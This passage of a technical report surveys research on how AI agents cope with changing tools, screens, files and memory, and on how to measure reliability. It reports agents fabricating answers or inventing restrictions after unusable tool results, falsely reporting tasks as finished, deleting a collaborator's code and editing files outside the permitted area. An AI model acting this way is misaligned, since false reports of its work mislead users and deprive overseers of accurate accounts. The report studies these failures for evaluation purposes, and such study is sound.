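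This can also happen without a rollback. During a gradual update, a company may run both versions at once, with a load balancer splitting requests between them. Kim and Kang reproduced this setup with two servers of each version. Every time a call written for the new version reached an old server, it requested a public repository.

Other suppliers make similar changes. Microsoft changed a default in the MCP server for its Azure cloud between two consecutive test releases, so a call that omits one argument no longer creates a resource with public network access.

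#### Why comparing descriptions is not enough

A team could compare each tool's description before and after an update. This would reveal GitHub's new default, because the description changed along with the code. But a tool's code can also change while its description stays the same.

Kim and Kang found two examples of released software whose behavior changed between versions. DBHub, a server that gives agents access to databases, has a read-only mode. In version 0.22.2, one call changed the database despite this mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call with an error. An older release of a server for the version-control program Git treated an argument as a command option and created a file. A newer release rejected the argument, though the server's relevant description was identical in both. Both changes fixed flaws, so an agent gets a useful error after the upgrade, but a rollback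 restores the old flaw without any visible sign.

Telling the model to reread the tool's schema did not solve the problem either. In eight trials, the instruction never made the software request a fresh copy from the server.

#### Tying a call to the version the model saw

Kim and Kang propose a method called formation-consistent dispatch. It works through the host, the software that runs the agent's tool calls, and a gateway between the host and the servers:

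1. When the model writes a call, the host stores the contract the model saw, the arguments, and the exact version and configuration of the tool.
2. The host may also record one replacement version. To qualify, the replacement must keep this particular call within its approved effects. A program works this out from the tool's source code, using rules that a person has reviewed. For the name-only call above, it finds that version 1.3 would create a public repository and rejects that version. It accepts version 1.3 for a call that includes `private: true`.
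3. The gateway uses the original version as long as it is available. It switches to the recorded replacement only after the original has been retired and no earlier call is still running or has an unknown outcome. If neither version can run the call, the agent has to write a new one and obtain any required approval again.

They compared this with three simpler policies. Six calls were waiting when version 1.4 was retired, leaving only version 1.3. Three of the calls specified `private: true` and three left it out.

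| Policy | Explicit calls completed | Name-only calls completed | Requests for public repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run calls only on the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Block the other version for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Allow the other version for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Check each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Six calls are enough to show how the policies differ, but not to estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. The method also needs rules written in advance. Kim and Kang wrote four sets, each for one operation of one server. These handled 29 of 32 releases without edits, while the other three had changed their code too much and needed human review. A company with hundreds of tools would have to write many rules. In a cloud test, the method added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call when calls ran one at a time. With 32 calls at once,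 it cut the number of requests the system handled per second by 37%.

#### Stating the argument explicitly

A much simpler remedy for the GitHub case is to include `private: true` in every call, which makes the repository private under both versions, even when old and new servers run side by side. A team can make the argument required in the contract it shows the model, or have the scaffold add it. The same applies to any default that would matter if it changed, such as who receives a message or whether a file gets overwritten.

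Stating an argument explicitly works only if the server recognises it. The older Azure releases ignored the network setting, so stating it would not have helped. Explicit arguments also can't protect against a change such as DBHub's, where the same arguments have a different effect. Running calls only on a fixed version avoids both problems, but the comparison shows that it also stops harmless calls once that version is gone.

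### Failures with and without an error message

When a tool's result format changes, the agent usually has to notice the problem by reading the result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash responds when a tool returns nothing usable. They asked it for facts that only a tool could provide, such as an account balance, and had the tool return the same unusable result on every attempt. They counted two kinds of false response: giving a value the result didn't support, and blaming an invented restriction, such as having no access to account balances.

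| What the tool returned | False responses |
|---|---|
| An error status (server error or timeout) | 0.0% |
| Status "ok", text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "ok", no data | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", garbled value | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", the word "redacted" in place of the value | 45.3% |

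Each row with an "ok" status covers only 86 questions and the model is old, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. The difference between an error status and an "ok" status is clear. The model also did worse when the field held an unusable value than when the field was missing, so a supplier who removes `delivery_date` may cause fewer false answers than one who leaves a placeholder in it. Some of the counted answers would do little harm because they simply repeated the garbled text, which a user would notice.

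Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded. False responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Dip and colleagues tested services that silently returned wrong totals. After a warning that a result was suspect, 70.1% of answers were still wrong. When a short prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", 18.2% were wrong. A general request for care seems to do less. In Kraishan's test, telling agents to check every result did not make them notice more faults. These studies used different models and tasks, but they suggest that an agent needs a specific way to report that it has no answer.

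#### Errors that an agent has to discover

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested how agents recover from tool failures, using 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. They call a failure explicit if the tool returns an error and implicit if it returns a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative stock count. An agent counted as recovering if it retried after a temporary failure, switched to another tool after a permanent one, or stopped when no other tool could do the job.

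The table shows average recovery rates for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt included a warning that tools might fail and suggested ways to recover.

| | Explicit error | Plausible wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary failure | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent failure | 38% | 18% |

Most models retried after a temporary error but rarely questioned a wrong result, and they did even worse without the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks when all tools worked. When a tool temporarily returned wrong results, it completed 5.8% without the warning and 27.8% with it. The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 6.8% to 43.3%, still well below its 71.3% with working tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 ranked first and second overall, but the team had also used them to generate the tasks, which may have given them an advantage.

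#### Evidence that explicit errors do more damage

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, appear to have found the opposite. They tested 24 models on customer-service, everyday-assistance and search tasks, using a language model to disrupt either the user's messages or the tools' results while keeping each task solvable. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, and disrupting tool results did more harm than disrupting messages. GPT-5.2 completed 81% of the customer-service tasks without disruption, 72% with disrupted messages and 61% with disrupted tool results. Among the tool problems, execution failures did the most harm and incomplete results did comparatively little.

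One study measured the agent's success rate, which falls when a tool fails outright because the agent loses information and may be unable to finish. Zhu and colleagues instead measured whether the agent responded correctly to the fault, and they counted stopping as correct when nothing else was possible. Their agents often recovered from a temporary error by calling the tool again.

In Kraishan's test, a missing tool clearly reduced recovery but a wrong value did not, even though agents noticed wrong values far less often. The test checked the final state of the simulated system, and a wrong value changed only what the agent read. An agent could therefore leave every record correct and still tell the customer the wrong amount. A company concerned about false answers should grade the agent's final message as well as the records, because a success rate based on records alone may make explicit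 errors look like the larger risk.

### How an agent finds a control on a screen

An agent that works through web pages or apps receives a new view of the screen after each action and chooses what to click or type next. It can identify a control, such as a button or a text field, in two ways.

Some agents read the page's structure, which browsers store as a tree of elements called the DOM (document object model). The scaffold turns this tree into a numbered list, where the refund button might appear as "14: button, Issue refund", and the agent asks to click element 14. Other agents see a screenshot and give the coordinates to click, such as 812 pixels from the left and 430 from the top.

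A moved button doesn't necessarily cause an error, because the agent gets a new list of page elements or a new screenshot at every step. Problems arise if the screen changes after the agent has looked at it but before it acts. For example, if a banner loads and pushes the page down, a click at the old coordinates may land on "Cancel order". A script that relies on stored coordinates would fail in the same way after a layout change.

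Agents often do better when they can read a page's structure than when they see only screenshots. On the benchmark WebPageBench, Qwen3.8-27B completed 74% to 76% of tasks when its scaffold provided the page's structure and 48% when it saw only screenshots. The scaffolds also differed in other ways, so the kind of input may not explain the whole gap.

#### Pop-ups, delays and confusing labels

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents under 42 kinds of everyday screen disturbance. The agents attempted 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, each in a clean and a disturbed version. Six agents ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Human testers completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within the agents' limit of ten steps.

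Every agent solved fewer tasks on disturbed screens, with relative losses from 13.8% to 78.6%. Self-Operating Computer, the strongest agent, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. The two phone agents each solved 14 of 35 tasks (40.0%) on clean screens, but on disturbed screens one solved 9 (25.7%) and the other 3 (8.6%). With so few phone tasks, the exact percentages are uncertain.

| Kind of disturbance | Examples | Relative loss in tasks solved |
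|---|---|---|
| Timing | Content appears late, or an incoming call interrupts | 35.3% |
| Meaning | Labels are misleading or contradict each other | 26.7% |
| Behaviour | Controls respond to a click in unexpected ways | 23.1% |
| Appearance | A pop-up covers part of the page, or the text gets larger | 16.0% |

Effects ranged from almost none for a blurred grey page to failure on every task for incoming phone calls. A test that changes only colours, text sizes and positions would therefore miss the most harmful disturbances.

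Agents that clicked by coordinates lost comparatively little performance when a page's appearance changed, while several that selected page elements lost more. This is surprising because visual changes would seem to matter most to an agent that relies on screenshots. But the seven agents differ in many ways, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that the method of clicking caused the difference.

Disturbances such as pop-ups also led to more harmful actions. The Claude agent avoided the unsafe actions and consequences listed for each task in 98.6% of runs on clean screens and 78.6% on disturbed ones. For the weaker phone agent, AppAgent, the share fell from 100% to 54.3%.

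These results probably overstate task completion, because they count the best of three attempts and an agent in production usually gets only one. GPT-5.5 judged the runs, including those of agents built on GPT-5.5, although it agreed with human judges on task completion in 94% of a sample.

#### The same task with a different widget

A redesign can replace a control with another that serves the same purpose. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of such changes on six mock websites, including a hotel search and a rail ticket office. The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants. Most variants change exactly one thing, while the request and the conditions for success stay the same.

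In one rail task, the agent has to choose 4 October 2026 as the departure date. The original page shows a calendar, so one click on the right day is enough. The variant has a field where the agent must type the date in the required numeric format. An agent that understood the request could still fail by swapping the day and month.

The sites record what the agent did, such as which date it selected, and a program compares this log with the conditions, so no language model is needed to judge the run. This is a good design for measuring the effect of a new widget, but the published results combine originals and variants, so they don't yet show how much any widget reduces accuracy.

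An agent's own report of what it finished can be unreliable. With the OpenManus scaffold, GPT-5.6-Luna reported finishing all 152 tasks, but the logs showed that it had finished only 59%. With another scaffold, OpenHands, the same model reported finishing 64% and had finished 63%. Agents can also underreport. Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenHands reported finishing 46% of tasks when it had finished 57%. Each combination ran only once, but a 41-point gap is too large to be chance. A scaffold that reports success every time would hide any loss from a redesign, which is another reason to grade agents from the application's records.

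#### Screens that differ between users

Many apps arrange their content by what each person has read, bought or saved, so an agent may work on a developer's test account and fail on a customer's. For *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) created ten fictional users with different interests and filled simulated versions of ten apps, including Reddit and Spotify, with matching content. The apps' structure stayed the same. Each of six agents attempted 120 tasks per user, or 1,200 in total. The agents ran on open-weight models small enough to be practical for phones, apart from one larger model for comparison.

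The agents completed 50.0% of tasks on average, from 43.8% for one user to 53.1% for another. With 720 runs per user, chance alone could typically produce a gap of up to about 6 points between the best and worst of ten users, so personalisation probably accounts for only part of the 9-point difference.

The agents completed only 17% to 26% of the tasks for all ten users, depending on the agent. These figures overstate the effect of personalisation, because even an agent with a 90% chance of success for every user would succeed for all ten only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

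Park and colleagues also divided each task into smaller goals. Agents achieved these about 12 percentage points less often on screens with personalised content than on screens that were the same for everyone. Part of that gap may arise because a personalised screen often requires finding one item in a long list, while a shared screen may only require pressing a navigation button. But the errors suggest that agents do have difficulty with similar items. In one run, the agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling down to the right one. In another, the requested video was already visible, but the agent chose a different one from the same list.

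Training on several users' screens reduced the problem. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on demonstrations of the tasks raised its success rate from 47.5% to 55.1%, but did not improve the share of tasks that succeeded for all ten test users. A second stage of training rewarded the model for completing the personalised steps, comparing its attempts on two users' screens at a time. This raised the success rate to 64.5%, and the share of tasks that succeeded for all ten users rose from 20.0% to 27.5%. None of the test users had appeared in training, but the apps and types of task had, so the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar apps.

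A team that can't train a model can still test its agent on accounts with long and varied histories. A new test account contains few items that the agent could confuse with the right one.

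## Changes made while the agent is working, and outdated memory

A change made during a task is usually harder for an agent to handle than the same change made before the task started. When an agent reads a file, the scaffold copies the contents into the model's context, the text that the model receives at every later step. If somebody then edits the file, the copy does not change, and the agent keeps using it unless it reads the file again.

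Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call such a copy a stale observation. In their example, an agent that maintains a shop's software reads that shipping is free for orders of at least 100. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent says the order doesn't qualify. An agent that started after the edit would have read 50 and answered correctly.

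In their test, agents answered 40 questions from files in a workspace. When the files were correct from the start, all three models answered every question correctly. In the other runs, the agent first read a false version of a fact, and the test software corrected the file immediately afterwards. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model then answered correctly.

| What the agent received after the correction | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
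|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The old and new text, which it had to view before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| A repaired context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice helped mainly when it led the agent to read the file again. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 runs in which it reread the file, and in 6 of the 22 in which it didn't. The repair method, called Concord, replaces the old text in the context after a small edit. After a larger edit, it removes the text and requires the agent to read the file again. It can't correct a summary, plan or decision that the agent has already based on the old text. The test was small and artificial. Every question depended on a fact that changed at the worst moment.

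A reminder does not always make an agent check whether its information is still current. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 5 book clinic appointments and changing a location after the agent had seen it. The agent succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, 2 of 16 when the page added a reminder and a link to the original record, and 15 of 16 when the page showed the current location.

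In a second workflow, the reimbursement limit changed while the agent was processing an insurance claim. Opus 5 rechecked the policy unprompted and succeeded in 10 of 10 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 1 of 10, but 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy again. Opus 5 may have done so much better here than with the clinic because the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval, a hint to recheck that the clinic instructions lacked.

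### SWE-Shift: two continuations from one saved state

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that uses paired runs to test how agents handle changes partway through a coding task. The agent starts the task, and at a set point the test software saves the conversation, the files and the state of the tools. The software then restores that state twice, and the agent continues once with nothing changed and once with a change relevant to the task.

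The benchmark has 120 scenarios, ten in each of 12 families, based on real issues from 17 repositories. The change arrives at nine different points in each scenario, which gives 1,080 cases for each system tested (a model together with its scaffold).

| Group | Families of change |
|---|---|
| Code, tools and state (7) | A user adds code; a user changes an interface; a collaborator edits the target code; a collaborator edits code it depends on; a process, port or lock changes; a tool, login or session changes; an external action has a different effect from the one reported |
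| Requirements (3) | A hidden constraint becomes visible; a reviewer corrects earlier work; the goal changes |
| Evidence (2) | A result describes an earlier state; a result belongs to another request, branch or session |

A continuation counts as successful only if it passes every check that applies to it. Besides the task's own tests, these checks may require the agent to keep a collaborator's valid work, avoid forbidden side effects, or look at the current state before editing.

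#### Paired success and retention

For each case, let $C$ be 1 if the agent succeeds without the change and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the same for the continuation with the change. The paired success rate is the share of cases in which both are 1. It also gives credit if the agent had correctly finished the task before the change was due. The conditional retention rate is the share of successes without the change that the agent repeats with it:

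$$\text{retention} = \frac{\sum w\,C\,S}{\sum w\,C}$$

The weights $w$ make each family count equally. The table gives the results for 8 of the 17 systems, in percent.

| System | Success without the change | Success with the change | Paired success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35 | 24.79 | 20.34 | 30.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01 | 18.33 | 16.88 | 26.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76 | 16.09 | 14.78 | 26.54 |
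| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22 | 12.56 | 11.30 | 23.94 |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41 | 12.09 | 8.20 | 25.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.37 | 10.29 | 8.83 | 29.15 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50 | 7.97 | 7.10 | 34.63 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 10.71 | 4.12 | 2.10 | 14.97 |

All 17 systems did worse with the change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of cases without the change. It succeeded in both continuations in 20.34% of cases, or 30.20% as many.

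Some of that loss is ordinary variation between runs, which probably also explains the roughly 4% of cases where Astra succeeded only when the change was present. But chance can't explain the whole loss. If a system succeeds in 67% of cases on average, at least 67% of its successes should recur in a second unchanged run, and a retention of 30% is far below that. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 11%, and its retention was 15%. Retention is therefore a poor way to compare the weaker systems, including Kimi-K2.6, which has the highest retention of all.

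#### Which changes did the most harm

Agents handled some changes to code best. When a user added code to the part the agent was editing, Kimi-K3 had a paired success rate of 63.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 had 60.8%. When a collaborator changed code that the target depended on, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 57.3%.

In two families, no system had any paired success. In one, a tool, login or session changed, so calls that had worked earlier became invalid. In the other, evidence became outdated, such as when an agent is about to rely on a report that describes an earlier version of the project. Sixteen of the 17 systems also scored zero when a process, port or similar resource changed.

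The timing of the change also mattered. Among the four systems with the highest success on unchanged tasks, paired success was 12 to 20 percentage points lower when the change came at one of the last three scheduled points than at one of the first three. By then an agent has more old material in its context and more finished work to revise. But several weaker systems did slightly better with late changes. The changes were also scheduled by number of actions rather than by progress, so different systems may have been at different stages of the work.

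#### All 39 tests passed

In a scenario involving Django, the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to make two database operations cancel out when the first adds an index and the second removes it. Partway through, a collaborator added a method that decides when such operations may be combined. The agent noticed the method and at first used it in its fix, but later deleted it and compared the index names directly.

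All 39 original tests passed because none of them covered the collaborator's method. A separate check found that the method was missing. In a real project, the agent would have reported a working fix, and the collaborator would have discovered the loss later, perhaps when other code called the method.

#### How strict the benchmark is

The headline drop doesn't estimate how agents perform after an ordinary change at work, because Huang and colleagues included a scenario only if an agent that ignored the change would fail. They also confirmed that a scripted solution could succeed with the agent's tools, but whoever wrote that solution knew about the change. In some scenarios, the agent can see only the repository's status and recent edits, and has no command for running tests and no open shell. These limits apply with or without the change, but they make an unexpected change harder to investigate.

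A score of zero can also reflect failures that the change didn't cause, because paired success requires the agent to succeed without the change as well. The study includes detailed records of 24 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, four of them from the two families where every system scored zero. In all four, the agent failed even in the continuation without the change, so the change can't be the only reason for those zeros.

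In the same records, the measured effect of the change depends heavily on the extra checks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 11 of the 24 cases without the change, and in 4 of those 11 with it. In five of the other seven, the task's own tests still passed, so judging by those tests alone would have given 9 successes instead of 4. The 24 cases were also used to develop the benchmark, so they are not a random sample.

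Those five failures were not equally serious. Deleting a collaborator's method is a serious failure, and so is the one in Fluentd, a log collector, where the repaired code accepted a confirmation meant for a worker process that had since been replaced. In a third case, the agent correctly added a package to a version report but failed partly because it also edited a test file outside the permitted area, though many teams would welcome an extra test. The original tests are therefore too lenient, but requiring the agent to pass every check is stricter than some teams would need.

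*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder effect using the original tests. While the agent was working, a simulated user made a small edit that conflicted with the task. The average success rate of nine models fell by 7.7 points, but the two strongest, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, lost less than 2 points. Edits that did not conflict with the task made almost no difference. On 25 longer tasks from another benchmark, the same two models lost more, 10 and 8 points.

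The two benchmarks also require opposite responses. The agent has to overrule the user's edit in SWE-Touch, because it is wrong, and keep a collaborator's edit in SWE-Shift, because it is valid. In SWE-Touch, 63.3% of the failures examined still contained the conflicting code. An agent that reversed every unexpected edit could do well on SWE-Touch but badly on SWE-Shift. To do well on both, an agent has to work out whether each edit is right.

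#### Fresh information helped more than extra tokens

Huang and colleagues tested possible remedies on five systems, none of them among the four strongest. They first added a notice that something had changed, then a way to read the current state, and finally removed the dialogue from before the change. Together, the three measures raised paired success by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 10.9% and 17.5%.

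Removing the old dialogue produced the largest gain in four of the five systems, including 5.5 points for MiniMax-M2.7. This suggests that the old text lowers performance even when the agent has been told about the change and can read the new state. But the team tested each measure only in combination with the previous ones, so removing the dialogue without supplying the current state might not have the same effect.

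Each continuation normally had a budget of one million tokens. Raising it to two million and then to four million added between 0.8 and 2.7 points each time. Raising it from four million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points in total, so most of the remaining failures did not happen because the agent ran out of tokens.

### Memory from earlier tasks

Many agents also keep information between tasks, such as saved conversations, notes in a file, or a script that worked. This memory can go out of date just as an observation can, but the change may come weeks later, in a session where nothing else refers to the old version.

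Outdated records written by people can cause the same problem. Amazon attributes one outage in its online shop to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. How much AI contributed to Amazon's outages is disputed. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that a draft of an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the final version did not. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

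#### When experience is worse than none

In November, Xu, Yin and colleagues measured how past success with a tool affects an agent after the tool changes (*Experience Rot*, 2026). They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. An agent successfully completed a task on one version, then received a similar task on either the same version or the other one. Fresh agents received only the second task.

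In one run, the calendar's `attendees` field had been renamed to `guests`. The tool contract listed `guests`, but the agent repeated its earlier call with `attendees`. The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent reported that it had scheduled the meeting.

| What changed | Where the agent could find the new rule | Fresh agent | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
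|---|---|---|---|---|
| A field name, structure or set of values | Tool contract and documentation | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| A field name, structure or set of values | Documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| The meaning of a number | Documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| The meaning of a number | Neither; only the stored record revealed it | 63% | 100% | 23% |

A number's meaning changes if, for example, priority 1 goes from being the highest priority to the lowest. Fresh agents in the last row often succeeded only because their usual assumption happened to be right. Experienced agents did even worse after a change because they had learned the opposite rule. When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience reported the task as done in 347 of their 348 failed runs.

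The main cause was that experienced agents stopped checking. When only the documentation gave the field names, fresh agents always searched it before writing, but experienced agents did so in at most 6% of runs. One agent noticed that the current contract no longer listed a field but used the field anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

Agents with more practice succeeded less often in changed tasks. Their success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. The effect of outdated experience also depended on the form of the memory. In tasks that required some remembered information, success was 53 percentage points lower with outdated experience than with valid experience when the earlier task was still in the conversation. The gap was 27 points when the agent had saved a memory file, 20 when it retrieved selected notes,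 and 30 when it had saved a script as a skill.

#### Which instructions agents followed

The researchers then tried several additions to help agents whose experience was outdated. The table shows the success rates with complete documentation and with documentation that omitted a number's new meaning.

| Addition | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation | Model calls per task, complete documentation |
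|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | Not tested | 3.9 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to check the documentation | 29% | Not tested | 4.0 |
| Same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |
| Tool returns the stored object after each write | 79% | Not tested | 4.6 |

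The instruction in the system prompt made things worse. Agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but in only 4% of the final ones. They may have thought they had already carried it out, since one wrote that it could search the documentation again but already knew the format. When the instruction was next to the new request, every agent searched. This solved the problem only if the documentation contained the answer, and it increased input tokens by about 40% even when nothing had changed.

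Reading the stored record after a write works even without complete documentation, because the record shows what happened. With no instruction, agents that repeated an outdated call and then read the record corrected their mistake in 94 of 97 runs. Those that did not read it failed in 183 of 184 runs. Qwen3.8-Flash read the record after every write and nearly always succeeded, while MiniMax-M3 never read it and succeeded in 5% of runs. Both models' results are for tools with complete documentation and contracts that listed the available fields.

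A tool can provide the same information without the agent requesting it. When each write returned the object as the service had stored it, success rose from 45% to 79%. When the agents' experience was still valid, they needed only 2.7 calls per task, so the larger reply did not cause extra work. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the reply showed that the object was in the wrong state, and the agent did nothing about it. Success rose from 33% to 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only from 7% to 43% for MiniMax-M3.

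Xu and colleagues measured these rates on services that silently accept outdated calls, and did not test one that rejects unknown fields. The services were small, each changed in only one detail, and the six models did not include the strongest available. The team tested most of the remedies only with the earlier task still in the conversation, where the harm was greatest.

#### Memory is still worth keeping

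*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that memory helped overall despite unannounced changes. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, and 20 models worked through them in sequences of 16 to 32. GPT-6 Astra averaged 25.9 out of 100 when the test software erased its memory after each task, and 77.5 when the model kept its memory. With memory, it scored 42.1 on the first task affected by a change.

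The two studies differ in how easily a fresh agent could learn the rules. In the calendar test, a single search provided complete documentation, so an agent lost little by starting fresh. ReScopeBench limits how much an agent can explore, and each change invalidates only part of what the agent knows, so erasing all memory after an update would discard much that is still correct.

Agents were better at keeping valid information than at replacing outdated information. In 487 cases where a model had correctly recorded the old information, its notes contained 21% of the required updates after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Over the same period, the notes retained about 90% of the information that was still valid. The best of the 20 models, Gemini 4 Argon, had recorded only 38% of the required updates after the first affected task.

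## What a reliability measurement should cover

A success rate shows how often an agent fails. It doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time, whether it gives any warning, or how much damage it does. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure four dimensions of reliability, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is how alike an agent's results are when nothing has changed between runs.
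- Robustness is how much of its success it keeps when wording, tools or surroundings change.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how rarely it breaks a rule and how little harm follows when it does.

### The twelve metrics

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. In the table, $\hat p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, $A$ is the success rate over all tasks, $c$ is the agent's stated confidence, and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

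| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over tasks |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between two runs' mixes of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps to edit to turn one run into another |
| Consistency | Resources | $e^{-CV}$, where $CV$ is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by the mean |
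| Robustness | Faults | $\min(A_{\text{fault}}/A_{\text{original}},\ 1)$ |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and actual success |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher confidence than a random failure |
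| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of $(c - y)^2$ |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it broke one |

The overall score leaves safety out and gives the other dimensions equal weight:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{robustness}} + R_{\text{predictability}}}{3}$$

For predictability it uses only the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for comments on new papers, criticises the equal weights. A bank, for example, loses far more when an agent breaks a rule than when the agent's costs vary. The reviewer also suspects that some metrics overlap, which would mean the average counts the same strength twice.

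#### Outcome consistency

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs gets an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. With three successes out of five, it gets 0.04. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. The measure is designed this way because a team can debug a failure that happens every time, or avoid giving the agent such tasks.

An outcome consistency score means little without the success rate, because an agent can fail consistently. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files, lists an agent that answered only 12.9% correctly but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, as high as any other agent's.

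The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it averages 0.2, because five results can't split evenly and are sometimes all the same by chance. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs. Figures from the study's preprint are too low for a different reason. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same result. The team has since corrected the formula.

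#### pass^k

The metric pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate runs of the same task, makes it easier to judge whether the agent can work unattended. Two agents with the same average success rate of 90% can differ in pass^8. If agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. If agent B always succeeds on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, its pass^8 is $(1 + 0.8^8)/2$, or about 58%.

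Raising the overall average to the eighth power would give 43% for both agents. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore calculate pass^k for each task and then take the average. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The pass^k estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three contain no failure, so pass^3 is 0.4. The shortcut $0.8^3$ gives 0.51. It overestimates pass^k on average because it can count one successful run several times. The estimate needs at least $k$ runs per task, so five runs are too few to estimate pass^8.

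A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. The two can favour different agents, as in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks with five runs each:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit all five times | 9 | 15 |

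Opus is the better choice for someone who can check several attempts and keep a good one. It is also slightly better on average when a single attempt has to be right, although *ExpertCrowd-SWE* recommends Astra for that case. Astra has the advantage in recurring work, where a team can find out which jobs it always completes and assign it those.

An average score can also be stable when task results are not. On the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied most from one run to the next, but the variation averaged out across tasks, so its overall score varied least.

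#### What the robustness ratio hides

Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks. When the tasks are reworded, it fails ten of those 80 but solves ten others. Its robustness score is a perfect 1 because the total is still 80, even though ten requests that used to work now fail. Because the score is capped at 1, it also doesn't show net gains, such as a rise from 80 to 85.

The ratio also leaves out the starting success rate. A drop from 20% to 19% and a drop from 80% to 76% both score 0.95. One agent on Princeton's GAIA page scored 1.00 on all three kinds of robustness with a success rate of 34.4%. A reader needs both success rates and how many tasks got worse or better.

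#### Calibration and discrimination

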